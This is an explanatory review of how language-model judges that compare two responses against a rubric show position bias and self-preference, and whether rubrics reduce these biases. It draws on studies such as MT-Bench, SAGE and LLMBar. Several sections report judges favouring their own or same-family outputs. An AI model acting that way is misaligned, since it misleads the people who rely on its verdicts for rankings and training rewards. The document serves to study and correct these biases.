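# Position bias and self-preference in language model judges that compare responses against a rubric

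## How a judge compares two responses against a rubric, and how it can be biased

Many tasks given to language models, such as explaining a medical condition or giving legal advice, have no single correct answer to grade against. Human graders are slow and expensive, so researchers and developers often use another language model, called a judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this practice. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, the judge GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the votes in which neither declared a tie, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Judges now rank models on public leaderboards and supply the rewards used to train new models, so a systematic error in their verdicts can affect both the rankings and the training.

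### Rubrics and the two formats

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a good response should meet. Some rubrics are general. Zheng and colleagues told their judges to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail for every question. Other rubrics are written for a single prompt by an expert, such as a lawyer or physician, who lists what a good response must contain, often as yes-or-no items. This takes a lot of expert time. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, cites a benchmark in which each item, including its rubric, took about three hours. Nagl also concludes that task-specific criteria improve judges' agreement with human graders more than anything else does, although in one comparison the added grading material lowered a model's agreement.

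A judge can apply a rubric in two ways. In single-response scoring, the judge receives one response at a time and scores it or checks it against each criterion. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two responses together and picks the better one or declares a tie.

Suppose a user asks how to get a red wine stain out of a wool jumper. Response A reads: "Blot the stain with a clean cloth and do not rub. Dab on cold water with a little wool detergent, then rinse. Never use chlorine bleach on wool." Response B reads: "Press a dry towel on the stain, without rubbing. Mix white vinegar with cool water, try it on an inside seam, and then dab it on the stain." The rubric has four items of equal weight.

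| Rubric item | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Blotting, not rubbing | pass | pass |
| Cold or lukewarm water, not hot | pass | pass |
| Warning against chlorine bleach | pass | fail |
| Test on a hidden patch first | fail | pass |

A judge that scores each response separately gives both three out of four. For pairwise comparison, the prompt would contain the question, the four rubric items, both responses and an instruction such as: "Decide which response meets the criteria better. Answer A, B or tie." The judge then has to weigh a missing bleach warning against a missing patch test, and the rubric has no rule for doing so.

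Scoring two responses separately always gives a comparison too, since the higher score wins and equal scores make a tie. But as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a preference for A doesn't by itself show which criteria A met. Separate scores therefore provide more information than a comparison alone.

The main reason is that scores stop distinguishing between responses once the responses are good. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained a model on rubric scores. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a judge scored them. In 24.5% of these groups all eight scores were identical, so the model could learn nothing from them. In 95.5% of the tied groups, every response scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, found the same problem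 in medical question answering, where the share of fully tied groups rose from 2.80% in the first pass through the training data to 7.73% in the third. They used a pairwise judge, given the full rubric, for the tied groups only. In one case it caught a calculation error in one of two responses that had met the same criteria.

People can also find comparison easier than scoring against a rubric. In JudgmentBench, an experiment Nagl reports, practising attorneys graded legal answers written at three levels of quality. The correlation with the intended order was .91 for their pairwise judgments and .15 for their rubric scores. However, the experimenters had produced the three levels by prompting, so quality varied on every dimension at once, which makes ordering unusually easy. In a study of real law-school finals that Nagl also reviews, pairwise comparison with the professor's rubric added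 nothing.

A judge asked to pick a winner tends to pick one whether or not the responses differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of strong responses 50 times each, both by scoring each response alone and by choosing between the two. When scored alone, the responses in a pair differed by an average of only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale with one judge and 0.36 with the other. The same judges still picked winners when comparing them, for reasons that may have little to do with the rubric.

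### Position bias and the order swap

Position bias is a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated it with pairs of very similar answers, which they made by having GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice. They showed each pair to a judge in both orders, with a prompt that explicitly said to avoid position bias. Claude-v1 gave consistent verdicts on only 23.8% of the pairs and favoured the first answer on 75.0%. GPT-3.5 was consistent on 46.2%. GPT-4 was consistent on 65.0%, and on the rest it favoured the first answer six times as often as the second.

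Claude-v1 favoured the first answer largely because it was labelled "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the two assistants, the share of pairs on which it favoured the first answer fell from 75.0% to 11.2%. The test was designed to be hard, with answers that even people could not always tell apart. The models date from 2023, so the percentages are out of date, but the method is still in use.

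In an order swap, the evaluator shows the judge response A first and response B second, records the verdict, and then repeats the comparison in a fresh prompt with the order reversed. Since "the first one is better" means A in one prompt and B in the other, the evaluator must convert each verdict from a position to a response before comparing them. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when the same response won in both orders and called everything else a tie. They also mention an alternative that requires fewer judgments, which is to judge each pair once in a random order and rely on a large number of pairs to balance out the effect of position.

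Tests for position bias yield three quantities that people often confuse. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the preferred response changes when the order is swapped. The direction of the bias is whether those flips favour the first position or the second. Random instability is the judge's tendency to change its verdict when given the same prompt again, with the responses in the same order.

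Suppose two judges each compare 100 pairs of responses in both orders, without declaring ties. Each pair has one response from a model called Alder and one from a model called Birch. Each judge picks the same response in both orders for 70 pairs, choosing Alder's in 35 and Birch's in 35.

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Same response wins in both orders | 70 | 70 |
| First place wins both times | 28 | 15 |
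| Second place wins both times | 2 | 15 |
| Flip rate | 30% | 30% |
| Alder's wins when Alder is always first | 63 | 50 |
| Alder's wins when Alder is always second | 37 | 50 |

The two judges have the same flip rate, but only Judge X favors one position. Someone who used Judge X in one fixed order would report a clear win for whichever model came first, while Judge Y would give an even result in either order.

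Judge Y's balanced flips do not make it a good judge. We would expect the same results from a judge that had firm preferences on 40 pairs and chose at random on the other 60. Its random choices would differ between the two orders about half the time, giving 30 flips, 15 in each direction, and would agree by chance on the remaining 30 pairs. Judge Y could also be perfectly repeatable but favor the first response on some kinds of question and the second on others. Swapping the order cannot distinguish these explanations, so one has to repeat the same prompt in the same order and see whether the verdict holds.

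Very high flip rates are easier to interpret because independent noise cannot explain an expected rate above one half. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show that if a judge picks its preferred response with probability *p* each time, regardless of order, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds one half. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first response shown with probability *q* flips with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is never below one half. Of the four open-weight judges they tested, Gemma 2 flipped on 78.8% of pairs, more than independent noise can explain. A judge that only followed position would have to pick the first response about 88% of the time to flip that often. Yi 1.5 flipped on 53.4% of pairs, just above one half. Llama 3.1 (47.3%) and Qwen 2.5 (42.1%) were below one half, so we cannot tell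 from the flip rate alone whether they show noise or a milder position bias.

Yagubyan uses "flip rate" differently, to mean the share of repeated trials that depart from the majority verdict, which averaged 13.6%. This mainly measures instability on repetition, but Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the responses between trials, so the figure may include some position bias.

### Measuring the three quantities separately

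In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) use a separate measure for each of the three quantities and test 15 judges on MT-Bench and DevBench, a software-development benchmark.

Repetition stability is the share of trials in which the judge gives its most frequent verdict when the same prompt is repeated unchanged, averaged over prompts. Position consistency is the share of pairs for which the same response wins after the responses swap positions. If there are no ties or errors, it equals one minus the flip rate.

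Preference fairness measures which place the flips favor. It is the number of flips toward the second place times their share of all flips, minus the same product for the first place, rescaled to run from −1 (every pair flips toward the first place) to +1 (every pair flips toward the second). For Judge X above, the difference is 2 × 2/30 − 28 × 28/30 = −26, or −0.26 after dividing by the 100 pairs. For Judge Y, it is zero.

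Their results show the same contrast between two real judges. On MT-Bench, Claude-3-Opus and GPT-3.5-Turbo both had a position consistency of 0.70, but their preference fairness was 0.22 and 0.06 respectively. With 30% of pairs flipping, the largest possible value is 0.30, so most of Claude-3-Opus's flips favoured the second response, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's were close to balanced.

Shi and colleagues conclude that these results were not just noise, because capable judges generally had repetition stability above 0.85 and the best exceeded 0.95. These figures somewhat overstate the judges' consistency, since there were only three repetitions per prompt and a judge choosing at random between two options would still score 0.75 on average. But the conclusion holds after correcting for this. GPT-3.5-Turbo's stability of 0.96 would allow for random choices on roughly 16% of pairs, which would produce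 about 8 flips per 100 pairs, but it flipped on 30.

The position a judge favors can change with the task. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 (0.02) and Claude-3.5-Sonnet (0.01) were both almost neutral. On DevBench, GPT-4 favored the first position (−0.13) and Claude-3.5-Sonnet favored the second (0.22). A judge's bias measured on one kind of task therefore may not hold on another.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own output relative to that of unrelated models. Family preference is the same tendency toward other models in the judge's own series, as when one Qwen model judges another. Both can occur in either format, but position bias, as defined here, requires the judge to see two responses together.

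The early evidence for self-preference was much weaker than the evidence for position bias. Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that judges gave to six models with the win rates that humans gave them. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. However, both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers wrote that their study "cannot determine" whether the bias exists. Self-preference is hard to isolate because a judge's own responses may actually be better, and it is hard to rewrite a response in another model's style without also changing its quality.

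An order swap is no help with this. A judge's own response remains its own response wherever it stands on the page.

### A simple additive model

It is convenient to put these influences into one sum. For a pair of responses A and B:

**leaning toward A = quality gap + position term + self-preference term + noise**

The judge picks A when the total is above zero and B when it is below. The quality gap is positive when A is the better response. The position term is positive when A is in the position the judge favours, and it changes sign when the responses swap positions. The self-preference term is positive if the judge wrote A, negative if it wrote B, and zero if it wrote neither. Noise is the variation between identical runs.

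In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) use a model of this kind, with a preference term for each pair and a position term for each judge. The model handles ties separately and has no self-preference term. They show that verdicts from one order reveal only the sum of preference and position, so no amount of data from that order can separate the two. Giving each judge one fixed position term is a simplification, since Shi and colleagues found that position bias varied a lot between benchmarks.

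As an invented example of the sum, suppose the position term is 0.5 in favour of the first response, the judge wrote B and has a self-preference term of 0.3, and there is no noise. If A is much better, with a quality gap of 2.0, the leaning toward A is 2.2 when A comes first and 1.2 when it comes second, so A wins both times. If the gap is only 0.2, the leaning is 0.4 with A first and −0.6 with A second, so the verdict depends on the order. Without the position term, the leaning for this smaller gap is −0.1, so the judge picks its own response although it is slightly worse.

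Biases of the same size therefore decide far more verdicts when the quality gap is small. Consistent with this, Shi and colleagues found that position consistency rose with the quality gap between the models being compared, while prompt length hardly mattered. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the correlation is built into the measure. They estimated the gap from the judge's own verdicts and counted each flip as half a win for each side, so a model whose comparisons mostly flip gets a win rate near 50%. With a consistency of 0.40, for example, its measured gap cannot exceed 0.20 on a scale that ends at 0.50.

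A judge can pass an order-swap test on easy pairs and still be unreliable on close ones, which are the pairs evaluators give to a pairwise judge when rubric scores tie. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how verdicts vary between runs, ruled out position bias only for a pair of models of clearly different strength. It did not include a full-scale swap on near ties, where a position effect could still be present. In the medical study by Zhu and colleagues, 847 tied groups of eight responses gave four pairs each, nearly 3,400 in all. Only 120 of those pairs produced a preference that held in both orders.

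## Three views of what a rubric does to a biased judge

A rubric should help most when two responses are nearly tied, because it specifies which small differences matter. Whether it helps depends on the cause of the bias, and researchers have offered three explanations. The judge may lack a fixed standard, the side-by-side format may distort its judgment, or the bias may be part of the judge model itself. Some researchers draw on more than one of these explanations.

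### No fixed standard

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a judge should work out what a question calls for regardless of how the answers vary. Otherwise it may change its standard to suit each pair, for example by rewarding depth when one answer is long and thorough, then brevity when another is short and clear, even though the question is the same. Feng and colleagues call this "situational preference". To prevent it, they have the judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair of answers to that question.

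In the wine-stain example, the verdict depends on how the judge weighs A's bleach warning against B's patch test, so a shifting standard could look like position bias. A judge might give extra weight to whatever the first response got right. With A first, it gives the bleach warning a weight of 0.6 and the patch test 0.4, so A wins by 0.2. With B first, the weights switch and B wins by 0.2. The order changes the quality gap itself, which explains the reversal without a separate position term in the sum. A rubric that fixes both weights at 0.5 makes the pair a tie in either order.

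If A had passed every item that B passed and one more, A would have won under any positive weights. Shifting weights can therefore flip a verdict only when each response does better than the other on at least one item, which is common among responses of similar quality. A rubric without weights therefore leaves the judge some freedom to choose the winner.

If the standard shifts from pair to pair, we would also expect cycles, in which A beats B on accuracy, B beats C on depth and C beats A on clarity. A judge with one quality scale and a constant position bias cannot produce a cycle from verdicts that hold in both orders, because a response that wins in both orders must be higher on the scale. Cycles would be better evidence for situational preference than flips are, but they seem to be rare. Feng and colleagues needed 4.08 changes per question to make Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on closely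 matched answers coherent, and inconsistent verdicts on single pairs account for at least 3.75 of them. The judge's standard may still depend on which response it reads first, but it does not seem to change much from one pair to the next.

In *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation*, Saha, Levy and colleagues (2023) attribute models' weaknesses as judges to a lack of planning and self-consistency. In their method, the model draws up criteria from the question alone, compares the responses on each criterion in a separate prompt, and then combines the results, so its assessment of a response's clarity cannot affect its assessment of accuracy. The method still swaps the order of the responses, so it does not rely on the criteria alone to remove position bias.

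The same reasoning can apply to self-preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, suggest that a judge may recognise its own formatting and then rate the response higher in every respect. They make the judge choose a winner on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, and the majority decides. A familiar style has less influence on the answer to a specific question such as "which response is more accurate?" Among judges with a strong bias, this method reduced the measured bias by 31.5% on average.

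*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a study of judges that compare images, takes this explanation furthest. It argues that judges already know what people prefer and only lack an explicit way to apply that knowledge. As evidence, it reports that without a rubric, the gap between the two presentation orders was similar for judges of different sizes (30.2–34.6 points), which suggests that the bias is not due to a lack of capability. But rubrics that the judges produced without human examples only reduced the gap to 27.8–31.6 points, while rubrics guided by human preferences reduced it to 8.9–10.3. If the judges had already known everything they needed, their own rubrics should have reduced the gap nearly as much, so the human guidance seems to have added something they lacked.

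### The side-by-side format

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) compare the judge to an interviewer choosing between Alice and Bob for a research engineering job. Alice speaks more fluently, but Bob may have stronger technical skills. An interviewer who considers them side by side can easily notice the difference in fluency and may pick Alice because of it. Assessing each candidate alone would make it easier to focus on whether that person could do the job. The paper cites psychological studies from the 1970s in which people facing complex choices relied on a few superficial features.

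Language models may not behave like interviewers, but Jeong and colleagues also looked at how model judges explained their mistakes. They used pairs in which one response looked impressive but failed to follow the instruction, and asked the judge to describe the strengths and weaknesses of both before choosing. In 64 of the 100 wrong verdicts whose explanations they read, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the poor response but chose it anyway. A missing standard cannot easily explain these cases, because the judge had found the relevant fault.

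In one case, the instruction was to give an example of artificial intelligence. One response listed many applications, and the other described a robot vacuum cleaner. When the judge discussed the two together, it praised the list for its breadth. When it reviewed the list alone, it noted that the instruction was to give a single example.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, call this kind of error "distracted evaluation". A judge is distracted if, for example, its evaluation changes when someone rewrites a response in a more confident tone without changing how well it meets the stated criterion. Tripathi and colleagues argue that comparison amplifies such differences, whereas a response scored alone has no other response beside it to make its tone stand out. The problem should be worst when two responses are equally good, because the only differences between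 them are then irrelevant. Their pairwise judges rarely declared ties between such responses, although the prompt stated the criterion and allowed ties.

On this view, a rubric helps mainly by letting the judge check each response separately, so position bias between responses cannot arise. Separate scores are hard to compare if the judge invents its own scale, but a list of yes-or-no items largely solves that problem. Separate scores also cannot form cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), which Tripathi and colleagues count as another advantage over comparison.

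In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) offer a related hypothesis about self-preference. Their judges received the same rubric items in both formats, but self-preference was more severe when they compared responses than when they scored each one separately. The researchers suggest that direct comparison with another model's text may make it easier for a judge to recognise and favour its own. If they are right, adding a rubric to a pairwise prompt does not remove the main cause of self-preference.

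Jeong and colleagues acknowledge a limit to this argument. Comparison distorts verdicts on misleading pairs, but it also brings out differences that matter, which may improve verdicts on ordinary pairs. On ordinary pairs, their judges agreed with people more often when comparing responses than when scoring them separately.

### The judge model

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, studied judges that score a single response by choosing from a list of scores, each with a description. Given the same prompts, some judges favoured the first option in the list and others the last. Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias is "a property of the model, not of the rubric layout". If so, a rubric may add to the problem, because it gives the judge another list whose order can bias its choice.

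Opposite biases under identical prompts show that judges differ, but wording may still have an effect. Claude-v1, for example, favoured the first answer far less often after Zheng and colleagues renamed the two assistants. Xu and colleagues provide better evidence. They tried several rewordings and none removed the bias, although worked examples at both ends of the scale weakened it by about a third.

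Pombal and colleagues make the most direct case that self-preference persists even with a specific rubric. Their judges scored responses one at a time against items such as "no commas", which leave the judge no choice of standard. Many of the judges still passed their own failing responses more readily than those of unrelated models, so vague criteria and direct comparison do not explain all self-preference. Pombal and colleagues conclude that self-preference is "not just an artifact of evaluation methodology", and they expect that removing it will take training or correction while the judge runs.

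One possible origin of the bias is the training that teaches models what people like. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that explicit criteria helped Qwen3 judges pick whichever response in a pair the criteria favoured. But the judges remained less accurate when the criteria went against the crowd's usual preference. The study's explanation is that the judges had absorbed that preference in training and it led them to depart from the criteria. The finding concerns popular taste, so it is only an analogy for position bias and self-preference, but it shows how a judge could understand a rubric and still not follow it.

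*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) looks for self-preference inside the model. While the judge compared responses, the researchers applied steering vectors, which push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction. Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the verdicts in which the judge had wrongly favoured its own response. This suggests that the model represents self-preference internally, where it can be changed directly. However, some vectors also reversed many verdicts in which the judge had rightly preferred its own response, so they may have suppressed any choice of its own text, whether or not that choice was correct.

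If the bias is in the model, the remedy is to cancel it, for instance by averaging over several orders, or to train it away. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a pairwise judge, Rubric-ARM, whose developers shuffled the order of the responses during training. Its results stayed stable when the order changed, but RRM-7B, another trained judge, scored 75.8 on an instruction-following test in one order and 29.6 in another. Rubric-ARM also writes and uses rubrics, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of its stability came from the shuffling. *FairJudge* (2026) also uses training to make a judge resist the effect of answer order, with pairs of good and bad verdicts as the training data.

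### What each explanation predicts

| Source of the bias | Flip rate | Self-preference | Near-equal responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed standard | Falls once the judge has a fixed rubric, even with both responses in view | Falls as the criteria become more specific | The rubric helps most here |
| Side-by-side format | Stays high in comparisons despite the rubric; cannot arise when the judge scores each response alone | Falls when the judge scores each response alone | Comparison produces arbitrary winners; separate scoring produces ties |
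| Judge model | Changes little with the rubric; the favoured position depends on the judge | Persists even with objective items and separate scoring | The judge's usual leaning decides, with or without a rubric |

All three explanations could be partly true. In the additive model, a loose standard makes the quality gap unstable, a side-by-side format enlarges the position and self-preference terms, and the judge model determines the direction and baseline size of those terms. Each explanation can account for the higher flip rate on near-equal responses, so it is more useful to test whether a rubric reduces the flips.

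Jeong and colleagues provide some evidence of how the first two remedies combine. On their misleading pairs, GPT-3.5-Turbo chose correctly 36.1% of the time in plain comparisons. Its accuracy rose to 53.9% when it first wrote its own criteria, to 54.2% when it first reviewed each response separately, and to 58.3% when it did both. Each remedy added about 18 points alone, but together they added only 22, so they seem to correct many of the same errors. Even the best result is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The test measured resistance to misleading responses, which is related to position bias and self-preference but distinct from both.

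The explanations are easiest to tell apart when an experiment changes only one thing. If an evaluator adds a rubric but keeps both responses in the prompt, flips should fall substantially only if the judge had lacked a standard. If the evaluator keeps the rubric and switches to scoring each response separately, any self-preference that remains on objective items must come from something other than vague criteria or seeing the other response. Introducing a rubric and separate scoring together would not separate these causes. Fewer flips also don't necessarily mean a weaker preference for one position, because a rubric could make the judge less erratic while leaving that preference unchanged.

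Researchers also disagree about whether to score each response separately. Tripathi and colleagues recommend separate scoring for tasks such as instruction-following because it keeps the judge from seeing irrelevant differences between responses. Yang and colleagues consider it vulnerable because, without another response for comparison, one attractive feature can raise a response's score on every criterion. They would show the judge both responses together and have it judge each criterion separately.

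## Whether a rubric makes verdicts less dependent on response order

Some experiments have changed the criteria and counted how often a judge's verdict flips when the order of the responses is swapped. Criteria made some weaker judges much more consistent, but strong judges gained little. In one test, criteria raised a judge's accuracy without reducing its flips.

### How SAGE measures instability

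Feng and colleagues, who proposed situational preference, ran the largest of these experiments. Their test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions, some from an existing benchmark and some from real conversations with chatbots. Each question has six answers, which make 15 pairs. The judge compares every pair in both orders, so a full run takes 19,500 verdicts.

The judge may pick either answer or declare a tie. For answers *i* and *j*, let *y*(*i*, *j*) be the verdict when *i* comes first: 1 if the judge prefers *i*, −1 if it prefers *j*, and 0 for a tie. A judge that ignores order gives opposite numbers when the answers swap places. The instability of a judge on one question is the share of pairs for which it does not:

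**instability = number of pairs with *y*(*i*, *j*) ≠ −*y*(*j*, *i*), divided by 15**

The suite's score is the average over all questions. It is close to a flip rate, but it also counts pairs where the judge picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other.

| Verdict with A first | Verdict with B first | Unstable? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | no |
| A | B | yes |
| A | tie | yes |
| tie | tie | no |

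A judge that always picks the first answer has an instability of 1. Even a useless judge that always declares a tie has an instability of 0. If order has no influence, noise can produce an average instability of at most two-thirds, which is the average for a judge that chooses at random among the three verdicts. With only two possible verdicts, the limit is one half. Some small models exceed the two-thirds limit. Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.815 on SAGE's harder answers, so order must have affected its verdicts.

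### Easy and hard pairs

SAGE has two sets of answers to the same questions. For the easy set, six models of very different strength each wrote one answer per question. For the hard set, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six answers, so they are much closer in quality. People who compared a sample of the pairs took 7.3 minutes per pair on the easy set and 10.4 minutes on the hard set.

| Judge | Instability, easy set | Instability, hard set |
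|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 0.502 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 | 0.573 |
| Average of all 13 judges | 0.147 | 0.413 |
| People | 0.145 | 0.332 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro was the most consistent of the thirteen judges on both sets, but even its verdicts were unstable on a quarter of the hard pairs. The difficulty does not seem to be specific to Gemini-2.5-Flash's style. When a Qwen model wrote the hard answers instead, instability barely changed for the judge tested, going from 0.388 to 0.386.

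The human figures include ordinary disagreement between people as well as any effect of order, so they don't show that people depend on order more than Gemini-2.5-Pro does, even though they appear to. Twenty graduate students judged pairs from 50 questions, and the researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different students so that nobody could remember an earlier verdict. The researchers compared each model only with itself.

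The models' scores also mix position bias with noise. Two of the researchers' checks suggest that noise contributes little to the scores on the hard set. In one, they had a judge repeat each of 800 comparisons 20 times and estimated that at most 3% of verdicts differ from the most common verdict on the same prompt. At that rate, noise would make the two verdicts disagree on at most about 6% of pairs, far below the hard set's average of 41%. But it could account for most of Gemini-2.5-Pro's 7% on the easy set.

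The other check varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. On the hard set, the instability of Qwen3-4B was 0.379 at temperatures of both 0.1 and 0.9, while that of Qwen3-30B was 0.405 at 0.1 and 0.415 at 0.9. If random variation caused most of the changed verdicts, we would expect many more of them at the higher temperature.

### One rubric per question

SAGE's ordinary prompt already includes the general criteria and the instruction to avoid position bias that Zheng and colleagues used. When the judge used its own rubric for each question, instability on the hard set fell by 16.1%.

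This comparison is between question-specific and general criteria, so it does not show the effect of giving criteria to a judge that had none. The wording of the general criteria seems to matter little. Feng and colleagues tried two other prompts with reworded lists on Qwen3-4B and found no material change in its consistency.

A 16.1% reduction would lower Gemini-2.5-Pro's instability from 0.250 to 0.210 and GPT-5-Chat's from 0.436 to 0.366, which is useful but leaves most of it in place. By comparison, the average judge's instability was 64% lower on the easy set than on the hard one. Specialised training also usually reduced instability more than the rubric did. Five of the six judges trained for evaluation were 21–35% less unstable on the hard set than the models they came from, though the sixth was 10% more unstable.

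Writing a rubric also makes the judge reason about the question for longer, which could help by itself. To measure this effect, Feng and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of another model, gpt-oss-120b. More reasoning made its verdicts more consistent, but by less than rubrics did, so rubrics seem to help in some way beyond adding reasoning.

The rubric's contribution is less clear. Feng and colleagues take the result as evidence that judges otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next. If so, a fixed rubric should above all make verdicts on different pairs more consistent with each other. They measured this consistency by counting ranking contradictions, the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit a single ranking, with ties permitted. The rubric reduced this count by 11.0%.

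That is less than the fall in instability should produce by itself. Every unstable pair adds at least one contradiction, because no ranking can agree with both of its verdicts. For the thirteen main judges, these unavoidable contradictions make up 89–98% of the count on the hard set. A 16.1% drop in unstable pairs should therefore reduce the count by at least 14% if nothing else changed. So the rubric seems to have made verdicts on single pairs more stable without making verdicts on different pairs more consistent with each other. This check is rough because the 89–98% comes from runs without the rubric, but it gives little support to the idea that the rubric worked by stopping the criteria from shifting between pairs.

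A self-written rubric can also be wrong. A judge that consistently applies a bad criterion will be perfectly stable, and its instability score won't reflect the mistake, because the score is calculated without correct answers. Feng and colleagues point out that judges with low instability tend to make fewer errors on other benchmarks, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 on a set of deliberately misleading pairs. But that correlation is across different judges, and stronger models may be both more consistent and more accurate. It therefore doesn't show that making one judge more consistent will make it more accurate, or the reverse.

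### Accuracy without consistency

The misleading pairs come from the LLMBar benchmark, where accuracy and consistency do not always go together. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) collected its 419 pairs for *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. In each pair, only one response follows the instruction. In most pairs, the bad response has some superficial appeal, such as a more engaging tone. Expert annotators agreed on the right choice 94% of the time. The judge could not declare a tie.

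The researchers tested GPT-4 with several prompts. In the plain prompt, they asked only for the better output. A second prompt added general rules, such as giving priority to whether the output "honestly executes the instruction". With a third, GPT-4 wrote criteria for the particular instruction, then judged the pair using both the rules and those criteria. With a swap prompt, which also included the rules, GPT-4 judged the pair in both orders and then resolved any contradiction between its two explanations.

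| Prompt | Accuracy | Same choice in both orders | Pairs that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.2% | 90.6% | 37 |
| General rules | 83.7% | 91.8% | 30 |
| Rules and self-written criteria | 84.2% | 89.5% | 38 |
| Rules and swap | 83.0% | 96.2% | 15 |

The percentages weight the benchmark's five subsets equally, though they differ in size, while the last column counts all 419 pairs equally. By either measure, the self-written criteria did not make GPT-4 more consistent. With the rules and criteria, it flipped on 38 pairs, compared with 37 with the plain prompt, though it was 7 percentage points more accurate. Most of that gain came from the general rules. Adding the criteria to the rules raised accuracy by another half a point and produced eight more flips, a difference small enough to be chance.

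The criteria corrected mistakes in which GPT-4 had preferred the appealing response in both orders, but had no visible effect on pairs where the verdict depended on the order. When a judge must choose, it gets such a pair right in one order and wrong in the other, so the pair counts as half an error. Subtracting these half errors leaves the share of pairs that GPT-4 got wrong in both orders, which fell from about 18% with the plain prompt to about 11% with the rules and criteria.

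GPT-4 flipped on fewer than one pair in ten to begin with, but the swap prompt still more than halved the number of flips.

### Criteria applied one at a time

Saha and colleagues obtained much larger reductions with Branch-Solve-Merge, in which the judge writes criteria for a question and compares the responses on each criterion in a separate prompt. They measured the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the responses, again with ties allowed. The table gives their results for the writing questions in MT-Bench.

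| Judge | Direct comparison | Branch-Solve-Merge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62.3% | 48.3% |
| Vicuna-33B | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 51.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4 | 17.3% | 17.0% |

Llama-2-70B improved by 34 points, and it also improved on every other kind of question. On science questions, for example, the share fell from 59.3% to 10.3%. GPT-4 barely improved. It started at the level that Llama-2-70B reached only with the new method.

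However, Branch-Solve-Merge changes several things at once. The judge gets criteria, considers them in separate prompts, scores each response instead of naming a winner, and combines the results. Saha and colleagues also tested simpler methods with Llama-2-70B on the same writing questions, which helps separate the effects of these changes.

| What Llama-2-70B did | Verdicts that changed with order |
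|---|---|
| Named a winner directly | 51.7% |
| Wrote criteria and applied them all in one prompt | 43.0% |
| Gave several verdicts and took the majority, without criteria | 35.7% |
| Scored both responses in one prompt, without criteria | 30.0% |
| Used Branch-Solve-Merge | 17.3% |

Adding criteria to a single prompt accounts for about 9 of the 34 points by which Branch-Solve-Merge reduced the share of verdicts that changed with response order. The criteria made almost no difference on first questions (42.7% without them, 42.0% with them), but on follow-up questions, which are harder to judge, they lowered the share from 60.7% to 44.0%. Two methods without criteria did better overall. Majority voting lowered the share by 16 points, which suggests that many verdicts changed because of random variation in a single explanation rather than a consistent preference for one position. Asking for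 a score for each response instead of a winner lowered it by 22 points. Much of the improvement from Branch-Solve-Merge may therefore come from scoring and combining, with the criteria mainly giving the judge separate things to score.

### A newer judge with a researcher-written rubric

In these three experiments the judges wrote their own question-specific criteria. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote the rubric themselves and used a much more recent judge, Claude Opus 4.6. They also gave the judge a different task, which was to say whether two hypotheses about an unexpected laboratory finding described the same biological mechanism.

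Each hypothesis was a chain of causes leading from an initiating event to the finding. The researchers had a model edit copies of these hypotheses, changing only the wording in some and replacing the first or a middle step of the chain in others. The judge then compared each original with its edited copy under three prompts. The first had no rubric, and the second had a full rubric that defined when two mechanisms count as the same, for instance when they share an initiating event and an essential route from it to the finding. The third used the same rubric but made the judge answer separate questions about the initiating event, the route and the outcome before giving its verdict.

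The rubric had no visible effect on how many verdicts depended on response order. Swapping the two hypotheses changed seven verdicts, or 5.6%, under each of the three prompts (no rubric, the full rubric and a step-by-step version). Repeating the comparison in the same order changed none, so noise cannot explain the seven. The rubric did have a large effect on the verdicts themselves. When an edit had replaced the first step, the judge called the mechanisms different in 38% of pairs without a rubric, 83% with the full rubric and 96% with the step-by-step version.

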